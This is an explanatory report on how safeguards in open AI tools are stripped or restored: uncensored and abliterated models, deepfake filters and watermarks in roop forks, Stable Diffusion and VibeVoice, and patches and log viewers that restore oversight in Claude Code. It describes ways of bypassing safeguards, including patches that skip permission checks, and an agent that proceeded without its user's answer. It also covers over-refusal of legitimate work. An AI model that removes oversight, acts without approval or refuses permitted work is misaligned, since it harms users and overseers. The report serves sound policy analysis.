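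Weidmann objects to the companies that decide what a model may say. In an interview for the Michigan Public article, he complained of "this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", and said the result was a "stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, it "will lock in power structure forever". He told Stokel-Walker that Heretic "turns a model into an answering machine". He compares AI to a search engine and regards criminal use as a consequence of AI models being tools.

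Hartford gave his reasons in a 2023 blog post called *Uncensored Models*. He argued that popular models reflect mainstream American values, which other cultures and political groups may not share, and that refusals get in the way of legitimate work such as writing a novel with evil characters. He also thought that a program on his own computer should do what he asked, and that people who wanted rules could add their own to an uncensored model.

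Others want models for specialised work. Lin and colleagues found 413 models that their makers advertised for offensive cybersecurity and 390 for medical advice or anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models are more likely to refuse requests. Makers advertised many more models, 3,446, for erotic or other adult role-play.

Some people who study the risks accept part of this case. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that models without safeguards can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, said the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

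But Hunter also pointed to a problem with the comparison to a search engine, since search results don't encourage the reader. He had seen abliterated models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful approval, and this worried him more than the information they provided. He suggested that such approval could make a bad situation worse for somebody isolated and angry.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agreed that determined criminals could strip a model of its safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that this is different from offering the finished product to everyone. Heretic weakens his point somewhat by reducing the work that a ready-made model saves. Downloading a file is still easier, though, and many people who would do that would never alter a model.

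The argument about power depends partly on how capable the models are. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That makes an uncensored model more useful both to people without access to a leading lab's systems and to attackers. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warned in November 2026 that nearly frontier-level ability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent". Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies defending themselves with the best closed models may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

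Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individuals train models on their own values, so that people who dislike a vendor's choices have an alternative to a model that refuses almost nothing. This would address many of Hartford's complaints, but not the wish for a model that simply does what it is told. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

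### What is known about harm

The clearest evidence shows interest in these models among people who might do harm. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. Most of these promoted applications, and in the others experienced users explained how to build cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. Michigan Public reported that one user of a cybercrime forum wanted an AI model for scam calls and another recommended Heretic. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. These reports don't show that the models gave useful answers or that anyone acted on them.

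The evidence on sexual content is stronger because people pay for services that offer it. Lin and colleagues found 183 Discord accounts whose owners said they had paid for Muah.AI, and treated that as a minimum. Journalists had reported that the service held role-play prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI has banned such prompts and begun to delete them, but the researchers found that some users disguised new ones to get around the ban.

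Capability tests show what a model might be able to do without safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to Stokel-Walker, the model produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate test it complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safeguards. An attacker would still need to find a target that had not fixed the flaw.

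Nobody has a good estimate of how many crimes models with their safeguards removed have contributed to. These models run on users' own computers, so the original vendor cannot see the requests or answers. A scam victim also cannot tell which model wrote the message. Even in a confirmed case, it would be unclear whether the altered model made a difference, because criminals can also trick mainstream chatbots into helping. Michigan Public notes that people have used chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence.

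## What happened to filters and watermarks in open media tools?

Open tools for making images, video and speech often include a filter that blocks sexual content or a watermark that identifies the result as AI-generated. Many of the versions in use lack one or both, but forks are only part of the reason. The developers of the most popular interfaces for Stable Diffusion wrote their own programs and left the filter out. In face-swapping, the best-documented fork without a filter attracted far less attention than the original. People copied VibeVoice, a speech model from Microsoft, within days of its release, and it is unclear whether the copies still label their audio.

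### Why one deepfake project rejected both

Face-swapping software puts one person's face on another person's body, usually in a video, and the result is called a deepfake. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed eleven people from one open-source face-swapping project, including developers, moderators and users. The project's leaders had published a statement against unethical uses and banned people from its chat server and forum for asking for help with pornography, but nothing in the software prevented anyone from making it.

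The leaders had discussed a filter that would recognise pornographic content, and a visible or hidden watermark that would identify a video as a deepfake. They adopted neither. Many participants saw "no point", because anyone could delete the safeguard from the code. Others said that forcing restrictions on people would "actively invade our user systems", which is a moral objection and would apply even to a filter that nobody could remove. One leader thought a filter would make matters worse. His argument was roughly this:

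1. Anyone can remove a filter from open-source code.
2. Somebody would publish a fork without the filter.
3. Users would move to the fork.
4. The fork would have no ethical guidelines and no moderators.
5. The filter would therefore leave the leaders with less influence over misuse than they had before.

The project had no filter, so its own history can't test this. Roop, a face-swapping program released in May 2023, is a more useful case. It needs only one picture of the face, and according to its documentation, the developers "have implemented measures" against inappropriate content such as nudity. By August 2023 there was a fork, *roop unleashed*, which advertises "uncensored deepfakes". So the leader was right that people can remove a filter and that somebody would publish the result.

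He also predicted that "everyone would start using the fork", but the evidence for that is much weaker. Ecosyste.ms' *Roop*, an entry in a catalogue of open-source projects, lists 29,760 GitHub stars for the original as of May 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *roop-unleashed* lists 2,416 for the fork as of December 2024, about 8% as many. Stars are a poor measure of use, since people seldom withdraw them after they stop using a program, and some of roop's 6,742 other forks may also lack the filter. The gap is still striking because the fork had a better interface and many more features, and its developer kept updating it long after roop's had stopped.

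The way Roop ended gives the leader's argument some support, though. Its author explained in an earlier version of the documentation, *Roop*, that a developer with write access had added a "problematic video" to the project's pages while the author was on a break in mid-2023, and that nobody noticed for two weeks. The author then gave up the project, not wanting to oversee software "with such ethical issues". The filter did not prevent misconduct by an insider, and the unfiltered fork continued after the author, who had cared about misuse, left.

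Another series of projects derived from roop lost its filter and later regained one. *roop for StableDiffusion*, an extension that added face-swapping to a popular image-generation interface, had a built-in check for inappropriate media. A later offshoot called ReActor did not, and *ReActor Node 0.1.1b for ComfyUI* told users that it had no filter and that they used it at their own risk. That version, for another image-generation program called ComfyUI, had about 1,780 stars in January 2025, according to RunComfy's *ReActor Node for ComfyUI*. The current edition, which ComfyDeploy's *ReActor Nodes for ComfyUI* describes as based on "blocked ReActor", has a nudity detector. Even a popular unfiltered fork can evidently depend on a host that may object to it.

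People who wanted to make sexual deepfakes already had an unmoderated community to join, so the leader's argument also wrongly assumes that one would exist only if a filter drove somebody to start it. His colleagues complained to Widder et al. that a rival project linked directly to a pornographic website and used that site's forums for technical support. DeepFaceLab, the best-known tool in the field, has a similar history. It began in 2018 as a fork of FaceSwap, according to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021). *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports that FaceSwap had a "zero-tolerance" policy on sexual content but no technical barrier to making it, and that DeepFaceLab's creators also built MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for sexual deepfakes. DeepFaceLab accounted for 74.8% of the generation methods identified in a sample of deepfake videos studied in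 *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2023). A fork with a permissive community thus became dominant even though FaceSwap had no filter.

Even if some users did leave, the filter might reduce misuse overall. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people want to make sexual deepfakes with the software and 20 give up when the moderators refuse to help, leaving 80. Now suppose the project adds a filter, and everyone who finds an unfiltered fork goes ahead. The filter increases misuse only if more than 80 of the 100 find one. If only five had given up when refused help, the threshold would be 95.

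The interviews suggest that the moderators didn't deter many people from making such videos. One leader admitted that people who make them are "not going to tell us". Another sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports but tried to ignore those uses because the reports helped him fix bugs. But the calculation leaves out newcomers whom a fork advertised as "uncensored" might attract, as well as the filter's harm to legitimate users, such as blocking harmless videos by mistake.

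One participant disagreed with the leaders. He thought a technical restriction "would stop a lot of people already", since people who want problematic pornography mostly care about the end result, not how the software works, though very good programmers would get around it. Widder and colleagues recommend studying how durable such restrictions are. The evidence from roop, though thin, fits this participant's view better than the leaders'.

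### Stable Diffusion's safeguards were easy to leave out

Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI and its partners released in August 2022, came with both safeguards that the deepfake project had turned down. The script supplied for running the model checked images for sexual content and added a hidden watermark. These features were in the code around the model rather than in its weights, so developers who wrote their own interface had no filter to remove and had to decide whether to add one.

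| Software | Filter for sexual images | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Original 2022 script | Built in | Built in |
| Diffusers, Hugging Face's programming library | On by default, but users can turn it off | For the later SDXL model, on by default if the user has the watermarking software |
| InvokeAI | Optional | Optional |
| AUTOMATIC1111's web interface | Only as a separate extension | Optional in some versions |
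| ComfyUI | Only through add-ons | None in the main program |

The interfaces that left the filter out became the most popular. In mid-2025, AUTOMATIC1111's interface had roughly 150,000 GitHub stars and ComfyUI about 80,000, compared with about 25,000 for InvokeAI. But AUTOMATIC1111's interface also appeared within weeks of the model and soon had a huge range of extensions, while ComfyUI gave users finer control over each step. People may have chosen them for these reasons, whether or not they cared about the filter.

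Few people would notice that a hidden watermark was missing, and fewer would install one. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators by making at least two pictures with each and running detection software on them. They found a hidden watermark in pictures from DreamStudio, Stability AI's own service, but none in pictures from the demonstration tools on Hugging Face's pages for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL, which used the same company's models.

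The open-source watermark found in models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs survived in six services that didn't mention a watermark in their documentation. Five of the six had it in only some of their pictures, which suggests that they inherited it with somebody else's code and weren't deliberately labelling their output. The researchers may have missed less common watermarks that their software could not detect.

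Of the 50 services, 19 (38%) had a machine-readable mark, but most of these relied on metadata, which is descriptive text stored in the image file. Social media sites often strip it automatically. Only nine services put a visible label on the picture, and five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying, so those users didn't need a fork.

Companies that both developed a model and ran their own service did much better, with eight of ten marking their output in some way. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that such companies benefit from marking because, for example, it helps them keep AI-generated pictures out of their training data or off their social networks. A small developer who builds an app on a downloaded model has little to gain from a watermark. The researchers would therefore like model developers to build robust watermarks into the generation process, so that developers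 who use their models would have to remove a watermark instead of remembering to add one. That would help with indifferent developers, but less with those who object to watermarks, since they have the weights and can modify the model.

Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was a more lasting change because no interface can switch it off.

### VibeVoice: withdrawn by Microsoft, kept by its users

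On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. It can also imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Microsoft's documentation listed three measures against misuse: an audible disclaimer in every audio file (such as "This segment was generated by AI"), a hidden watermark, and a log of requests to help detect abuse.

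Microsoft withdrew the code within two weeks. In a September 5 entry in the news log on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), the company wrote that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" and had removed the speech-generation code. It did not describe the misuse. On the project's website, also titled *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft wrote that it had disabled the repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible", a very demanding condition for software that people had already downloaded.

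The group vibevoice-community (2025) dates its backup to September 4, after the original repository and models had disappeared but a day before Microsoft's public explanation. Microsoft had released the code under the MIT licence, which permits copying. The developer of the add-on *VibeVoice ComfyUI* also copied Microsoft's code into their own project so that it would keep working.

Volunteers then extended the community fork beyond what Microsoft had released. They added unofficial fine-tuning code that lets users adapt the model to a new language or voice, and an optional setting that turns voice cloning off. The fork's last listed update, in December 2025, added support for a newer, smaller Microsoft model within a day of its release.

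It is unclear whether the copies still contain the disclaimer and watermark. The fork's main page mentions neither. A community-hosted version of the larger model, VibeVoice-7B, repeats Microsoft's statement that every file has both, but its example code generates and saves speech with no visible step that adds them. The underlying software may add them, or the statement may be left over from the original. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a redistributor's collection of the models, claims that all three measures are "baked into the released weights" and preserved in its copies.

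That claim can't be right about the log, at least, because weights cannot record requests or send them to Microsoft. Logging works only where somebody runs software that does it. The claim about the disclaimer is easy to check by listening to a generated clip, but nobody appears to have published an independent test of either the disclaimer or the watermark. It is therefore unclear whether the forks removed these safeguards or whether the safeguards still work.

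Microsoft has not restored the original speech code, according to a log that runs to March 2026. It also withdrew the larger model, but its GitHub page still links to the weights of the smaller original model. AEmotion Studio combines those weights with the community's code and takes the larger model from a copy that a user uploaded on September 4.

Microsoft's later releases are safer by design. The model it published in December 2025 speaks in a fixed set of voices, and the company has not released the component needed to create new ones. Leaving out a dangerous ability is harder to reverse than adding a disclaimer, because a fork's developers have to build what is missing. It also prevents legitimate uses, such as cloning one's own voice, and Microsoft made the change too late to affect copies of the first model.

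### Who chooses the tool and who is harmed

Filters and watermarks, like a chatbot's refusals, rarely protect the person who chooses the software. A watermark mainly helps strangers, so even honest users have little reason to demand one. Developers compete for users, and users lose nothing when a developer removes it. These incentives probably explain the history of Stable Diffusion's safeguards better than any wish to misuse the software.

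Women bear most of the harm from sexual deepfakes. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study of tools that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, found that women were disproportionately targeted and that public humiliation was a common motive. Some open models are built to depict particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) describes 34,440 downloadable image-model variants in a "Celebrity" category, 2,975 of them tagged "pornstar". It also found the tags "sex" and "sexy" more than 5,000 times. The developers of these variants were adding an ability rather than removing a safeguard, but without a filter in the interface, little stops people from using them for pornography.

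Watermarks and other labels mostly keep viewers from being fooled, so they are of limited use against nudifying tools. Ding and Suresh point out that many of these tools already label their pictures as fake, and that the people depicted can still suffer psychological harm, damage to their reputation and further abuse. They cite a survey in which labelling pornographic deepfakes as fictional did not make them seem less wrong. A filter would protect the people depicted by preventing the picture from being made.

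Labels are better suited to voice fraud, where being fooled is the harm. An audible disclaimer would ruin most scam calls, so scammers have a strong reason to remove it. A hidden watermark would bother scammers less, but it would not help the person who answers the phone, since few people run detection software during a call. It could help a bank or the police examine a recording afterwards.

A removable filter's effect depends on who is misusing the tool. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) found that 657 users had uploaded over 95% of the videos on MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025. Many were skilled enough to make deepfakes for money, at an average advertised price of $87.50, and a filter in an open-source program would hardly have slowed them down. One of the site's community leaders said that tools such as roop and DeepFaceLab had made faking easier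 for people with less time or technical skill, but did not specify whether those people were using the filtered version of roop.

Someone who acts on impulse against an acquaintance is easier to deter. Widder made a similar case in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, which is about licences that forbid harmful uses. He proposed thinking about misuse "in terms of probabilities rather than certainties", so that a measure is worthwhile if it makes some harm less likely or harder to carry out. The same reasoning applies to filters. Some face-swapping developers evidently agree. The *FAQ* for another program, FaceFusion, states that it does not allow sexual content "due to ethical considerations".

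An impulsive user doesn't need open-source software. Ding and Suresh count nearly 200 nudifying programs that let people without technical skills make a fake within minutes. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, researchers who studied twenty nudifying websites described how such sites offer customer support and pay commissions for referrals. For an impulsive user, a website is a much easier way around a filter than a fork. A filter in roop would protect that user's victim only if the user gave up before finding one of these sites, and nobody has measured how often that happens.

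The operators of such services are also best placed to enforce a filter, because it would run on their own servers. A participant in the deepfake project, who had seen server-based apps that screened out nude pictures, made this point to Widder and colleagues. Yet according to an audit cited in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), 70% of face-swapping services had no technical safeguard against generating nude images.

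## Can users restore oversight that a vendor has cut?

Users of Claude Code regained some of the oversight that Anthropic removed in 2026, mainly because they complained and Anthropic changed the program again. Unofficial patches also worked, but there is little sign that many people used them. The most popular community project was a separate viewer that reads Claude Code's logs. None of these projects is a fork in the strict sense, because Anthropic does not license outsiders to develop their own copies.

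### How the file names disappeared

Claude Code used to show the name of each file it read and how many lines it had read. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on January 27, 2026, replaced the names in the default display with a count, such as "Read 3 files", and did the same for searches ("Searched for 1 pattern"). The program still recorded the details, and users could see them with a keyboard shortcut (Sawers, 2026, *Claude Code hid file-access data*).

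Anthropic did not announce the loss in its changelog. For version 2.1.20, it listed only a change in the summary line's tense, from "Reading" to "Read" when the agent finished. Users had to discover the rest from what they saw on screen, and one later said they had felt like "the only person going crazy".

Much of the argument took place in February on the forum Hacker News, under a post by Boris Cherny (bcherny), who leads Claude Code. Many of the replies were about steering the agent. A chief technology officer explained that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business, so an agent can easily start in the wrong place. They wanted to see the file names for the first three seconds and then get on with something else. Another user said that they used to interrupt the agent when it opened the wrong files and give it more context,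 which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that count towards a user's bill or limit.

A screen reader user who runs technology at an accessibility company had a different problem. Screen readers speak every line in order, so this user couldn't skim a long display as sighted users can. With the names gone from the normal display, the user had to choose between "no information" and "all information".

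Others worried about security. One user had seen Claude Code read an SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers, and reported it to Anthropic on January 8, less than three weeks before the file names disappeared. A critic replied that anyone who relies on spotting one line in a stream of output was never secure, since the agent could also leak the key through an innocent-looking test. A list of files is indeed poor protection, but in this case it had just revealed a problem that "Read 3 files" would have concealed.

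### Anthropic's reasons and its changes

Cherny explained that the agent now did too much for the old display. When Claude Code first came out, its model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 a newer model, Opus 4.6, often ran for minutes, hours or days. Listing everything it did would fill the terminal, the text window in which Claude Code runs, and hide more important information such as edits. Anthropic's staff had tested the new display for over a month, and Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, though he gave no figures.

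This is a good argument for a shorter display, but a weaker one for showing only a count. One user asked what anybody was supposed to do with the number of files Claude had read. Cherny called the count a balance between showing too much and hiding everything. He thought Anthropic might hide more as models improved, but added, "I don't think we're there yet". Catching a wrong turn early also matters more in longer runs, because more work can be wasted.

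Anthropic first offered to solve the problem by changing "verbose mode", an existing setting for detailed output, so that it showed file names and search terms. A keyboard shortcut brought up the agent's reasoning and other details. This was close to what most critics had asked for, but many kept rejecting it because they assumed verbose mode still produced a flood of text. Cherny conceded that "we probably should have renamed it". The change also annoyed people who had liked the old verbose mode, including one whose scripts depended on its output.

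Version 2.1.45 followed on February 17, three weeks after the names disappeared. By default, it shows the current file or search term under the summary line while the agent is reading or searching. This helps the officer who wanted to check the first three seconds. It does much less for someone who returns later and wants to know what the agent has read, because the name disappears when the step ends.

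Users who want more detail can now set Claude Code to open every session in verbose mode, according to *UI & Display*, a guide to its settings.

### Patches that changed the program

Outsiders had been patching Claude Code's display since at least the previous summer. In August 2025, subscribers on flat-rate plans who ran the cost command saw no numbers, only a message that they had no need to monitor cost. Zechner (2025), in *Patching Claude Code for debugging and /cost support for Max users*, found this "very annoying" and published a tool that restored the session's token count and cost. The tool also disabled a check that made Claude Code quit when a developer tried to examine it with a debugger. Users had to reapply the patch after updates.

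Zechner did this months before Claude Code's source leaked. Anthropic had scrambled the program by "minifying" it, which replaces meaningful names with short, arbitrary ones. But the result was still ordinary JavaScript, so a patient developer or an AI model could find the relevant part. It is difficult to find again in the next version because the short names may have changed.

A later patch that restores the file names has a way around this. According to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, its documentation, the patch works in three steps:

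1. It searches for three text labels that occur together only in the code that draws the summary line.
2. From there, it works out which short names the current version uses for the list of files and the search terms.
3. It inserts code that prints them after the count, for example "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)".

The patch can therefore survive many updates, but it would fail if Anthropic changed those labels or rewrote that part of the display. It also restores less than its example suggests, because once the agent has read more than three files, the line shows only the last file's name and the number of others. After ten files, nine names are still missing, and one of those files could contain passwords.

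The best-known collection of patches is probably *tweakcc*, from the company Piebald, which lets users change Claude Code's colours, standing instructions and dozens of other details. It can show the model's reasoning without a keypress. Its documented features don't include showing the file names, but users can write their own patches for anything it lacks. The tool extracts the JavaScript from the installed program, edits it and repacks it. This works even on the native version, so Anthropic's switch to a binary in April 2026 made patching more awkward but didn't prevent it.

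An update to Claude Code erases the changes, but tweakcc saves the user's choices and can reapply them with one command. Piebald extracts the standing instructions from each new release within minutes and guarantees that edits to those instructions will work. It vouches for its other patches on only one version, 2.1.162 in one edition of the documentation, and warns that some may fail on earlier or later versions.

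Tweakcc can also reduce oversight. One option automatically accepts the agent's plan, which a user would normally approve first. Another, which Piebald marks with a prominent warning, removes a check that prevents people from skipping permission prompts while the agent has administrator rights. A count of tweakcc's users would therefore not show how many want to see more and how many want Claude Code to ask less.

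For users who would rather not run a patcher, a developer known as a-connoisseur published ready-patched copies of Claude Code that show each file and stream the model's reasoning as it works. According to ecosyste.ms' *Patch Claude Code* (2026), these copies display the name "Connoisseur's Code" at startup so users can tell when an automatic update has replaced the patched program.

### A viewer that reads the logs

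The claude-devtools viewer works without modifying Claude Code. It reads the transcripts that Claude Code already saves on the user's computer, which record the agent's actions and their results in each session, and displays them in a separate, searchable window. According to ecosyste.ms' *claude-devtools* (2026), it shows the path and contents of each file read, the exact edits, and the work of subagents, helpers that the main agent starts. It also breaks down what is using up the model's limited working memory.

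Unlike a patch, the viewer is not overwritten when Claude Code updates, and it can display sessions from before the user installed it. Someone who learns on Friday that an agent may have opened a customer database on Tuesday can check, as long as the log still exists. A patch that prints names on the screen is better for steering the agent quickly, because users don't have to look at a second window.

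But the viewer can show only what Claude Code writes to disk. In February 2026 Anthropic began hiding the model's "thinking", the reasoning text it produces before it acts. Cherny wrote in an April post that the change affected only the interface, that Anthropic made it "since most people don't look at it", and that it also made responses faster. But the locally stored transcripts no longer contained the reasoning either. The claude-devtools developers advertise "extended thinking content, fully visible", but their viewer cannot recover text that was never saved. An official setting brings back summaries of the reasoning, so users depend on Anthropic's cooperation here.

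The table compares how the projects can fail and how much attention they attracted. *matt1398/claude-devtools* and *delexw/claude-code-trace* are later profiles from beam, a site that tracks AI tools. The second profile covers another log viewer.

| Project | What can break it | Known uptake | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zechner's cost patch | Updates overwrite it | No figures | Published August 2025 |
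| Patch for the summary line | Anthropic rewrites that part of the display | No user figures; the complaint it answers had 184 reactions | Undated |
| tweakcc | Updates overwrite it, and individual patches may stop working | No user figures | Verified for version 2.1.162 |
| Ready-patched copies | Automatic updates replace them | 5 GitHub stars | April 4, 2026 |
| claude-devtools | Anthropic changes or reduces the logs | 3,202 stars in April 2026, about 3,900 later | No changes for four months at the time of the later count |
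| claude-code-trace | Same as claude-devtools | 370 stars | Changed 15 days before beam's count |

The viewer clearly attracted the most interest, but its stars don't measure demand for oversight. It also tracks token use and helps with debugging, so it is useful to people who never cared about the file names. By the later count its development had apparently stalled, and beam rated it "stale", though it may keep working for a long time if the log format stays the same. The much less popular claude-code-trace had more recent changes.

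Nobody has published figures on how many people regularly use any of these tools. The ready-patched copies had almost no visible following, but tweakcc could have many users who don't appear in its documentation.

### The agent that stopped waiting

The second dispute was about control. Claude Code has a tool called AskUserQuestion, which lets the agent stop mid-task and ask the user what to do, such as which of two designs to use. Until July 2026 the agent waited for an answer. In version 2.1.198, released on July 1, if nobody responded within 60 seconds, the program sent the model a message saying that the user might be away from the keyboard and that the model should proceed.

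Alders (2026) gives the fullest account in *Claude Code*. He wondered whether users would have to take their laptops to the kitchen while they made a sandwich, and what would happen if two agents asked questions in the same minute. A wrong guess could waste a lot of tokens on unwanted work, or do more damage if the agent was deploying software that other people relied on.

The release notes for 2.1.198 did not mention the timer. Users found it because Claude Code printed the notice "No response after 60s — continued without an answer" in their sessions. Anthropic publishes the changelog but not the code, so users could not have found the timer in the project's public history. Alders saw the notice in one of his own sessions, had Claude investigate the rest, and disclosed that most of the article was Claude's work. The main dates come from public records that readers can check.

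| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1, 20:45 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.198 |
| July 2, 02:54 | Aleksey Nogin reports the problem on GitHub |
| July 2, 03:45 | A commenter shares an undocumented setting that controls the timer |
| July 2 | Version 2.1.199 comes out with 24 items in its notes, none about the timer |
| July 3, 16:52 | Anthropic publishes the notes for version 2.1.200, which turns the timer off by default |
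| July 4, 18:04 | The report is closed |

Users therefore had a workaround 51 minutes after the first report and an official fix about 38 hours after it. The report attracted 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments. The workaround was an undocumented setting that Anthropic had built into the program, so users did not need to patch anything. But it helped only people who had noticed the problem and found the discussion, while the official fix also reached those who did not know that their agent had stopped waiting.

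Anthropic does not seem to have removed the mechanism completely. Four months later, its changelog for November 9 referred to an "undocumented" timeout field in the same tool. From that release, a program that runs Claude Code can no longer set the field through its answer to a permission request, which closed one way for the timer to return without the user's knowledge.

### Complaints worked better than patches

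| What users lost | What they got back | How most users got it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of files the agent read | The current name during each step; the full list in verbose mode | Official changes after complaints |
| The agent's reasoning | Summaries, if the user turns them on | An official setting |
| Unlimited time to answer the agent's questions | The original behaviour by default | An official reversal after complaints |
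| Session cost for flat-rate subscribers | The original display, for people who installed Zechner's patch | An unofficial patch |

The timing strongly suggests that complaints caused the first and third changes. Cherny discussed the file names with critics at length and promised further improvements, and Anthropic turned off the timer while the report about it was still open. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company also reversed course in June 2026, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The influence of the unofficial tools is harder to detect. The claude-devtools developer created the project on February 7, ten days before the current file name returned to the default display, but Cherny's explanations were about the complaints.

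Complaints didn't succeed simply because they had the most votes. In February the most popular request on Claude Code's GitHub page had 2,550 votes, over six times as many as the timer report later received. It asked Anthropic to support AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that rival agents read. Anthropic had not done so, and tweakcc's developers added support with a patch. Some users suspected that Anthropic wanted to make switching to a rival harder. Whatever Anthropic's reason, the request was for a new feature, whereas the timer was a recent mistake that was hard to defend and quick to undo.

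So patches are most useful when the vendor refuses to act, or while users wait for it to act. They also show that a change is feasible. The patch for the summary line, for instance, shows that Claude Code already has the names when it draws the line but doesn't print them. That undermines any claim that the names are hard to provide, although Anthropic's main argument was about clutter.

Official ways to customise Claude Code have made some patches less necessary. The program supports "hooks", commands that users write and the program runs at set points, such as after each action. Since February 28, hooks have also been able to send their data to a web address. A company could use one to record every file its agents open and store the list on another computer, where the agents are less likely to be able to alter it. Hooks take some skill to set up, but the vendor supports them and they don't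 need reinstalling after every update.

### The risks of an unofficial fix

Piebald runs other people's patch scripts in a restricted environment, but it warns that a script could still insert malicious code into Claude Code, which would run the next time the user opened the program. It advises people to inspect the proposed changes first, though few users could do that reliably with minified code.

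Ready-patched copies require even more trust. Their developer tells users there is "no reason to trust this repo" except convenience, and publishes the patcher so that they can build their own. The installation instructions for Macs also tell users to remove the mark that makes the operating system check a downloaded program. A viewer that only reads logs is safer because it leaves the agent unchanged, but those logs can contain private code and passwords. The makers of claude-devtools say that its standalone server sends nothing over the network, and explain how to run it without network access.

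The legal position differs too. Patchers such as tweakcc contain mostly their developers' own code, under a permissive licence that does not cover Claude Code. Anyone who distributes a complete patched copy is also distributing Anthropic's program, in which the company reserves all rights. The viewer avoids most of this problem because it neither contains nor changes any of Claude Code.

A user could also have kept the file names by staying on version 2.1.19. But Anthropic fixed several security problems over the following month. In version 2.1.34, for example, it fixed a bug that let some commands run without the approval that the user's own rules required. In 2.1.51 it fixed one that let certain commands in a project's settings run before the user had agreed to trust the project. Someone who refused to update would have kept one oversight feature but missed fixes to others. Turning off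 automatic updates after the timer incident had a similar drawback, and Alders found that it also stopped plugin updates.

### Somebody still has to look

A restored list of files protects users only if they read it. Cherny's point about longer runs applies here, because no one will watch a terminal for eight hours. The users who made the best case for showing file names wanted to see them for a few seconds at the start of a task, when they were already paying attention.

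Claude-devtools can alert the user when an agent opens a .env file, where developers often keep passwords, or when token use is unusually high. By the time a .env alert arrives, the agent has already read the file. The user can still stop the agent and replace the passwords, but only a rule that blocks access to the file would have kept them private. Claude Code has such rules, and they work even when no one is monitoring the agent.

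Users now have fewer built-in reasons to pay attention. Some customers at workshops in London in May 2026 felt pushed out of the programming process as agents wrote code for hours or days, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Cat Wu, Anthropic's head of product for Claude Code, responded that the system was "incredibly secure". Since then Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default mode for sessions in the terminal and in the editor VS Code. In this mode an automated classifier, rather than the user, judges most of the agent's actions, although users can still write rules that require their approval. The classifier may well catch dangers that a tired person would miss, but a user who rarely has to approve anything has fewer chances to notice that the agent is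 working on the wrong files.

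## Who adds safeguards that the original release lacked?

Companies and university researchers make most of the derivatives that add safeguards, usually to sell or use a product, satisfy regulators or publish research. Their best-documented work is on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The retrained versions of R1 refuse far more harmful requests than the original and lose little ability, but some also refuse harmless requests, and few people download any of them. The best-known safer alternatives to OpenClaw are new programs or wrappers rather than forks.

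### Why so many teams retrained DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. The full model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so DeepSeek also published six smaller "distilled" models. It made these by training existing models from Alibaba and Meta on R1's output.

DeepSeek-R1's safeguards were weak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the model gave harmful responses to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and called this "unsurprising" because DeepSeek had not trained it extensively for safety. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked R1 with 50 harmful prompts and succeeded with all of them.

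DeepSeek's own assessment was more favorable. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's safety as moderate, about equal to that of a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as superior when a separate "risk control system" checks the conversation.

Some companies saw a commercial opportunity in adding safeguards to R1. On January 31, less than two weeks after the model's release, Enkrypt AI (2025) announced that it had retrained a distilled version and reduced its overall risk by 47%. Enkrypt AI had used its own technique for generating safety data, so the announcement also advertised that technique.

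### RealSafe-R1 refuses more, including harmless requests

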